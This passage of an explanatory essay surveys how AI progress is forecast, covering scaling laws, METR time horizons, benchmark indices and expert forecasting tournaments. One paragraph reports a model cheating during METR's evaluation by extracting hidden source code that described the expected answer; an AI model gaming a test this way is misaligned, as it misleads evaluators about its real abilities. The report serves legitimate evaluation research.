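The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues had errors too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce it in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph.

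The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla, and their two other methods supported a ratio close to 20. They reported such a narrow margin of error for one exponent that they would have needed around 600,000 training runs to justify it, and they had probably done fewer than 500.

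One of the lead authors confirmed that the main cause was the team's fitting program, which had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical run.

The refit again gives about 20 tokens per parameter, so the practical advice survived. For Chinchilla, the different versions of the formula also give similar losses, but they diverge for much larger models:

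| Version | *E* | Size term | Data term | Loss for Chinchilla | Loss with 100 times the size and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.75 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 | 1.75 |
| Refit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 1.85 |

A forecaster who used the published formula would expect nearly 50% more improvement from those larger models than one who used the refit. The two formulas differ mostly in their values of *E*, which is hard to estimate until models get close to it. Lourie and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2026 when they fitted the law to several independent sets of 128 runs. The fits agreed near the data but had very different values of *E*. When they compared two network designs, the forecast of which would eventually perform better depended on whether they assumed both had the same *E*.

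The 20-to-1 ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train small models on far more text than that, because a small model is cheaper to run once trained.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known successful forecast from a scaling law is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss. According to the company's 2023 technical report, its researchers made the prediction shortly after training began, using runs with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute and no results from the GPT-4 run itself. The prediction was very accurate. ITER's designers, by comparison, are relying on their fitted formula for a machine only about twice the radius of the largest in their data.

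OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in which a solution counts only if it passes automatic tests. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate from models trained with about a thousand times less compute, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). This forecast was also accurate, although OpenAI left out the fifteen hardest problems. Performance on an individual problem could still get worse with scale while the average improved smoothly.

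The GPT-4 technical report gives the task "hindsight neglect" as an example of what remained hard to predict. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of the outcome. GPT-4 got almost every question right, although larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones and extending that trend would have led forecasters to expect a still lower score.

These forecasts are impressive, but outsiders can't check the calculation because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute. OpenAI also chose which forecasts to publish, so outsiders can't tell how many other tasks it tried to forecast.

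### Why loss does not determine abilities

Loss is an average over a huge amount of text, most of which is unrelated to any particular ability. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model improves so much at arithmetic that its loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. This improvement lowers its average loss by only 0.002. Someone watching the average could easily miss it, and even a perfect forecast of the average would not predict it.

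Models with the same loss can also differ in ability if they were trained on different data. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. A fair comparison requires measuring the loss of both on the same text, but the result depended on which text they used. RedPajama seemed the better training data for a question-answering test called CoQA when they measured loss on C4, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on computer code. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also cites a study that found substantial differences in performance between models with nearly identical loss.

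Lourie and colleagues, however, reported in 2026 that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. A researcher can use this to choose between two designs, because the one that needs less compute to reach a given loss will also need less to reach the matching abilities. But the result is little help in forecasting, because nobody has yet observed which abilities come with a loss lower than any model has reached.

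Someone who wants to use a model may need more than an accurate forecast of its test score. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of six self-driving systems that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, while two others have no simple pattern. A passenger would be much safer with a system whose failures are predictable, but could not identify one from the average.

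### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance while larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If a task takes ten steps and a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, the model has to get all ten steps right. Assuming that the steps are independent, steady progress on each step produces the following scores:

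| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a problem has many steps and an answer counts only if every step is right, improving a model's accuracy on each step from 50% to 70% barely raises its score, while improving it from 90% to 99% raises it sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic problems with partial credit for nearly correct answers, and the sudden jump in scores became a smooth curve.

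This explains many jumps well, but the jumps still matter because someone who needs a ten-step calculation needs the whole answer to be right. A forecaster who measures accuracy on individual steps can in principle predict the jump, but a small error in the per-step forecast becomes a large error over ten steps. If the forecast is 97% per step and the model reaches 99%, it completes 90% of tasks instead of the expected 74%.

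The explanation also doesn't cover every case. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite later work in which some jumps remained "stubbornly emergent" however they were scored. Other researchers have argued that certain abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a threshold. For many tasks, it is unclear what partial credit would mean, or people find a suitable measure only after larger models have succeeded. Wei and colleagues were therefore right that forecasters looking at the usual scores would have been surprised, even though the models themselves had often been improving steadily, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued.

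### How often task scores follow a curve

Lourie and colleagues also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Performance improved along a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

The same task also sometimes behaved differently across studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another. On BoolQ, a reading test, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

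This last example suggests that the 39% may not be a fixed property of language models. Lourie and colleagues relied on data from two earlier projects, and they think better methods might make more tasks predictable.

Krajewski and colleagues, most of them at Apple, got better results. They skipped loss altogether and forecast accuracy directly from compute, using a simple formula in which *Q* is accuracy and *C* is compute:

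−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

The logarithm deals neatly with the problem of all-or-nothing scoring. If a task has ten independent steps, −ln *Q* for the whole task is just ten times the figure for one step, so it falls as smoothly as the figure for one step does. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln *Q*. An accuracy of 10% then becomes 32%, 56% and 75% after three such increases. (For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted the scores so that guessing counted as zero.)

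They fitted this formula to smaller models, then used it to predict how larger ones, trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, would score on twelve popular tests. The average error was about 2 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

However, 6.7 times is a short extrapolation compared with the factor of a thousand for GPT-4's coding score. The fit also excluded results less than five points above chance, because those were too erratic. This is reasonable, but it means the method can't predict when a model will start to succeed at a task that all smaller models fail, which is what developers worried about a dangerous new ability would want to know.

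The three researchers behind the 39% figure later helped build a forecasting tool, described in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The tool is a neural network trained on the records of many publicly available models. It predicts a model's later scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens, without assuming a particular formula. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on tasks and model families it had not been trained on. This suggests that task performance is more predictable than the 39% figure implied, although the forecaster now has to rely on one neural network to predict another.

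### Reinforcement learning and extra attempts

Scaling laws for loss describe only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to good answers. A forecast of first-stage loss is of little use for predicting how much this further training will help.

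In 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues looked for a scaling law for this second stage, in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They fitted S-shaped curves to the early part of training and used them to predict the later part, including for one run of 100,000 hours. The predictions were good for stable training methods, but different methods levelled off at different levels of performance, so a developer who invents a better method can exceed a forecast based on the old one. The study is also weaker evidence about abilities the model was not trained on, because the test problems resembled the training problems.

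Performance also depends on how much compute a model uses to answer. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a programming problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, although its training loss hasn't changed. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to include the number of attempts, and on HumanEval its predictions for larger models or more attempts were off by about 3 percentage points on average. But more attempts help only if something, such as an automatic test, can identify the correct answer.

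A model's performance also depends on how much text it receives along with the question, and *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) proposes a formula that includes this amount. Each added factor makes it harder to describe a model's capability with a single number. A forecast for GPT-4's successor would have to specify how its developer will train it after the first stage and how much compute people will use for each answer.

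### Is a theory coming?

All these forecasts are extrapolations from fitted curves. In April 2026 Simon, Kunin and colleagues argued, in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, that researchers are beginning to develop something better. They call it "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics that describe how objects move. They give five lines of evidence:

1. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. In one kind, they can calculate the order in which the network learns different parts of a task, starting with the strongest patterns in the data.
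2. Networks become simpler to describe when they are infinitely wide or deep, much as a gas does when physicists treat the number of molecules as infinite.
3. Some overall measurements, including loss, follow simple laws.
4. Researchers increasingly understand the settings of training. With the right scaling rules, they can find the best learning rate on a narrow network and use almost the same one on a much wider network.
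5. Different networks often end up alike. For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

Some of this work is mathematical derivation. If the loss near its lowest point is shaped like a bowl with the formula ½*sx*², where *s* is how sharply the bowl curves and *x* is the distance from the bottom, each training step with learning rate η changes *x* to (1 − η*s*)*x*. When *s* is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and ends further from it than before, so the steps keep growing. With a learning rate of 0.01, this happens when *s* exceeds 200.

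In experiments, the sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and then stays near it, and training continues instead of failing. Researchers later showed that this happens because the overshooting itself pushes the network towards flatter regions. They can now predict some of the path that training takes quite precisely. So far, these predictions work best when every step uses the whole training set, and large language models don't train that way.

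The theory is much less developed for scaling laws. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponents, such as α and β, from the data and the network's design. Researchers have to estimate them by training many models and measuring the results. Predicting the exponents would be a major advance, comparable to calculating a superconductor's critical temperature from its structure. It would also help show when a scaling law should stop working.

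There are good reasons for doubt, since people have sought a theory of deep learning for decades and can still solve only networks far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues answer that researchers have only recently had such successful systems to measure, that the field has grown, and that most major sciences took decades to develop. They expect researchers to settle the open questions they list within about ten years. This is plausible, but it is a forecast based on the judgement of people who work on the theory. Nguyen is more cautious about the present and notes that deep learning's predictions usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the same law of gravity applies to a falling stone and the Moon.

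Even a successful learning mechanics might not predict particular abilities. Simon and colleagues want it to describe averages and other broad statistics, and say it should not try to describe everything. They compare it to physics, research that traces the mechanisms inside a trained network to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology, which they place furthest from their own theory. A developer might one day be able to calculate a model's loss before training any model, but still have to test the finished model to find out whether it can break into a computer network.

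## AI benchmarks and task lengths: extrapolating the frontier

Forecasters outside the AI companies rarely have the data to fit a scaling law for the next model, so they test each model after its release, plot the results against release dates and extend the line. The best-known trend tracks the length of the tasks that leading models can complete, and it has been public long enough to check against later models.

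### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays professionals to do each task as fast as they can and averages the times of the successful attempts. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took when checking the task. Each AI model being tested then attempts every task several times.

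Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 should succeed on 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours.

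The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. The 50% chance is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on each one can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

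### One year of extrapolation

In its table of January 2026, METR (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 a little over eleven months later. A forecaster who started from 60 minutes and assumed a constant doubling time would have expected the following:

| Doubling time | Basis | Forecast for February 2026 |
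|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend for 2019 to early 2025 | 3 hours |
| 4 months | Possible faster trend from 2024 | 7 hours |
| 131 days | METR's later fit to models since 2023 | 6 hours |
| 89 days | METR's later fit to models since 2024 | 15 hours |
| | Measured for Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

METR's main trend was too low by a factor of about four. The four-month figure was much closer, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that METR had raised it as a possibility in its original study. The 89-day figure was closest, but a forecaster in February 2025 could not have used it or the 131-day figure, because METR calculated both in January 2026 from models released as late as November 2025. In February 2025 the evidence for a faster trend covered only about a year, and, as with solar panels, a short record makes a large error more likely.

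The 60-minute and 12-hour figures are also not strictly comparable, because only the 12-hour figure includes METR's March 2026 correction of a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less (METR, 2026).

The choice of tasks matters more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly the four-month forecast. Nearly all of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks, on which Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 did well on similar tasks elsewhere, so the scores may well be genuine. But including those few tasks makes the four-month forecast look considerably too low instead of nearly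 exact.

Later measurements barely changed the longer trend. Poleg's dashboard, based on METR's results for 26 models, gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. Opus 4.6's horizon was twice what a 131-day doubling time starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have predicted, so predictions for the next model can be poor even when the trend is stable.

### Running out of long tasks

METR's set contains about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In January, it included 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those and had estimated the rest. It found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One rough correction would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule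 out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

Near the end of the range, the fitted curve can also shorten a model's horizon when its performance improves. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

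In June, METR (2026) began to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon is longer if such attempts count as successes than if they count as failures, and METR concluded that its result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

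By September, METR (2026) was testing Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate difficult tasks, including a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Such tests can show a good deal about what a model can do, but they don't add a data point to the earlier trend in task lengths.

### Why single benchmarks are hard to extrapolate

Models approach the maximum score on most benchmarks much sooner than they did on METR's tasks. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar puzzle environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score was about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9%.

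In March, scores were close to zero and forecasters had no upward trend to extend. By September, the higher score was near the maximum. The test could measure progress only in the few months between, and even then the choice of harness changed the score by 37 percentage points.

Ho and colleagues tried to get around this by combining many benchmarks. They assume that each model has a single capability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability:

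score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities and difficulties together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model has to be tested on every benchmark, as long as enough benchmarks are shared between models.

They put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On three invented benchmarks with a slope of 3, those models would score:

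| Difficulty of benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 23% | 88% |
| 5 | Almost 0% | 0.1% |

The improvement is the same in each row, but it is clear only on the middle benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, though its scale has larger numbers.

A single number hides some differences. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Nobody knows whether one point on an AI index is always the same amount of improvement, the way one degree Celsius is always the same amount of heating. The index can still rank models, but claims that progress has doubled in speed are less reliable because they depend on the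 scale.

### A backtest and an acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested their index by extending its trend from the start of September 2024, and the extrapolation slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They deliberately chose a difficult date, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was of this kind.

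This is encouraging, but it is only one forecast over one year, and it depended on the period used for the trend. In the full record, Ho and colleagues found that the pace increased in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. Between June 2024 and August 2025 the best score rose from at least 1.81 to 2.65. A forecast that extended only the pace from before April 2024 would have predicted less than half of that rise, and nobody forecasting in early 2024 could have foreseen the change from the index.

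The index also implied a fairly good forecast of METR's next results. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict METR's horizons well. Each increase of 0.55 units, about a year's progress on their overall trend, multiplies the predicted horizon by 7.6. Extending that trend from GPT-5 to February 2026 gives a horizon of about 8 hours. They didn't publish this forecast, but it follows from their formula, and it lies between METR's two measurements for Opus 4.6, which were 7 hours with the private-only restriction and 12 hours without it.

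Since then the index has kept rising at a similar pace, at least on some measures. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster.

Anthropic's figures show a much larger change. METR, which spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, found that progress on Anthropic's own index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi accepts that public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos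 and otherwise no change of pace.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the 1.9 figure. METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It is also easy to detect an acceleration that isn't there. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress at a constant pace, their method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They had designed the method to flag cases for further investigation. METR carried out such an investigation, but outsiders can't check most of its findings.

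### An S-curve instead of an exponential

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (February 2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit an S-shaped curve that levels off at least as well as exponential growth. Their curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, after which growth would slow. It fitted the past horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340.

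Later results contradict this curve. An S-curve of this type is steepest at half its final height. The best horizons around June 2025 were between 94 minutes (OpenAI's o3, released in April) and 138 minutes (GPT-5, released in August), so the curve should level off at roughly three to five hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the month the paper appeared, or 7 hours without the public tasks. METR had also published an estimate of 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5 in December, with a very wide margin of error, but Ge and colleagues' data ended in November.

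The close fit was partly due to how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimised errors in minutes, so the curve had to match the newest models, which have the longest horizons. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 20% error the same weight on an old model as on a new one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair. Their curve fitted the past better but forecast worse, as did the combined formula that Nagy and colleagues rejected for technology costs.

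Their second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. They show mathematically that a series of such curves can look exponential as long as each new technology starts to improve before the previous one levels off. In their fit, the underlying models improved fastest in November 2024, and reasoning would improve fastest in June 2026. Progress would then level off unless researchers made another breakthrough.

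Until about July 2026 this model gives nearly the same forecast as METR's long-run exponential, so Opus 4.6 was far above both. The forecasts diverge after July, but by then METR's tasks were too short to measure the leading models well. In November METR published new results from a set with much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. That is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, though a few months are too short to rule out a gradual slowdown.

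METR doesn't fit S-curves to its data because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the final level. This is a strong objection to any particular forecast of a plateau, but it also means that the data can't rule a plateau out. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to provide a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right about the fragility, although the largest error so far was in the opposite direction from the one they warned about.

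### The August audit

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, asked whether the public data are good enough to support such forecasts. He assembled a record of 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found three weaknesses in the data.

Only 7 of the 62 systems had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. None of the 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a horizon measurement. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the other 27, including every one from 2026. Forecasters who want to predict horizons from compute therefore have only seven data points, none from the latest models. This matters less for METR's own trend, which needs release dates rather than compute figures.

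A new version of a test may also stretch the scale on which progress is measured. METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, and seven systems in Costa's record had horizons on both versions. When the horizon doubled on the old version, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, although with so few systems the true figure could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6. METR had reported that the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. A stretch of that size would by itself reduce 165 days to about 137, so most of the apparent speed-up between the two versions came from the change in tasks. The new set may be better, as METR believes, but the difference is a reason not to read doubling times to the nearest day.

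Costa's last concern is that 52 of the 71 measurements in his record (73%) came from METR. If METR's tasks favour a particular kind of model, all 52 measurements share that bias. Costa stresses that this is not a criticism of METR, whose openness about its limitations made the audit possible.

He also acknowledges that he chose the systems himself, partly to study the link between compute and capability, so the 73% applies to his sample, not the whole field. Epoch's index is somewhat reassuring, because the scores Ho and colleagues calculated from other benchmarks explain about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. But the two measures could share a bias, since both rely mostly on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

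### Benchmark tasks and real work

OpenAI has since published figures from its own researchers' work, where tasks are less tidy. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Drawing METR's curve through these figures gives a rough comparison:

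| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

(This treats the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they are for much shorter tasks than either group.)

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, fairly close to the pace on benchmarks, but its level in October was much lower than the 12 hours METR had measured for Opus 4.6 in February. The 80% horizon hardly grew. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar conclusion about the 80% level and argues that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He is right about the level, but his case about the growth rate is weaker because it depends on which success rate one chooses. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно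 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also notes OpenAI's warning that employees may have changed the tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If they assigned harder ones, the figures understate the progress.

METR's November update points to the same gap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on work relevant to AI research, including tasks that call for judgement. One task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who applies the trend in coding tasks to work of this kind is therefore making a separate, untested forecast.

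## AI experts and forecasting tournaments

No trend line shows when AI will be able to do every kind of work, so most forecasts of human-level AI rest on judgement. People have been making these forecasts since the 1950s. The early ones were usually far too optimistic, as were some recent ones about particular products. But since 2022, AI has often improved faster than researchers and skilled forecasters expected.

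### Early optimism

In a November 1957 talk written with his colleague Allen Newell, Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Computers would also write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

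None of what Simon and Newell predicted in their 1957 talk had happened by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about sixty years, although a person had thought of the problem. Simon and Newell were therefore right that machines could play chess and prove theorems at this level, but their dates were about thirty years too early.

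Their confidence had some basis, because their program Logic Theorist had recently proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. But people had already proved those theorems, and nobody could measure how much harder the next problems would be.

Simon went further in 1965, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. By 1985, no machine came close. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. This forecast is vaguer, but it is hard to find an interpretation under which it had come true by 2000. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he later said it had misquoted him.

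People remember these predictions because they failed, so they are a biased sample. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala assembled a better sample of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predicted dates were similar to non-experts'. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

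### Driverless cars and radiologists

In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience a self-driving car. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. That took eight years instead of five, so the forecast was not terrible, but it counts as a miss under the 30% rule used for the graded lists of technology forecasts.

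Elon Musk did much worse at forecasting self-driving cars. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020. The drive did not happen on time, and Tesla started its taxi service only in June 2025, with a small fleet in Austin and an employee in each car. Musk had an obvious commercial reason to be optimistic, but such forecasts also run early because a car that can complete one demonstration journey may still fail too often for a taxi service.

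Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of deep learning, had less commercial interest in his forecast. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Hospitals still train and employ many radiologists, and the United States has a shortage of them.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The narrower claim is easier to defend, since AI has matched radiologists at spotting certain conditions in some studies. But a hospital deciding how many radiologists to train needed a forecast about the whole job, which also involves examining patients, advising other doctors and taking responsibility for the diagnosis.

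### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons with superforecasters, people with exceptional results in earlier forecasting competitions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters took part in four stages over four months, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

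One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on this and on the scores that language models reached on three benchmarks:

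| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts did better on every row, but they still gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. The four failures are also not fully independent, because all four outcomes came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and anyone who missed that would probably have missed them all.

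The forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology.

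On the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the average individual in either group did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

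### Grading the AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Among other things, it asked them when AI would reach milestones such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander graded the forecasts for 32 of these milestones as of 2023.

The 2016 panel did well. Alexander counted eleven milestones that AI had reached, six before the panel's median date, two in the predicted year and three slightly late. Five others were overdue. The panel correctly predicted that AI would be able to write a good high-school history essay in 2023. Only one milestone fell outside the panel's 90% range. The researchers had been almost sure that AI would by then beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, but it had not.

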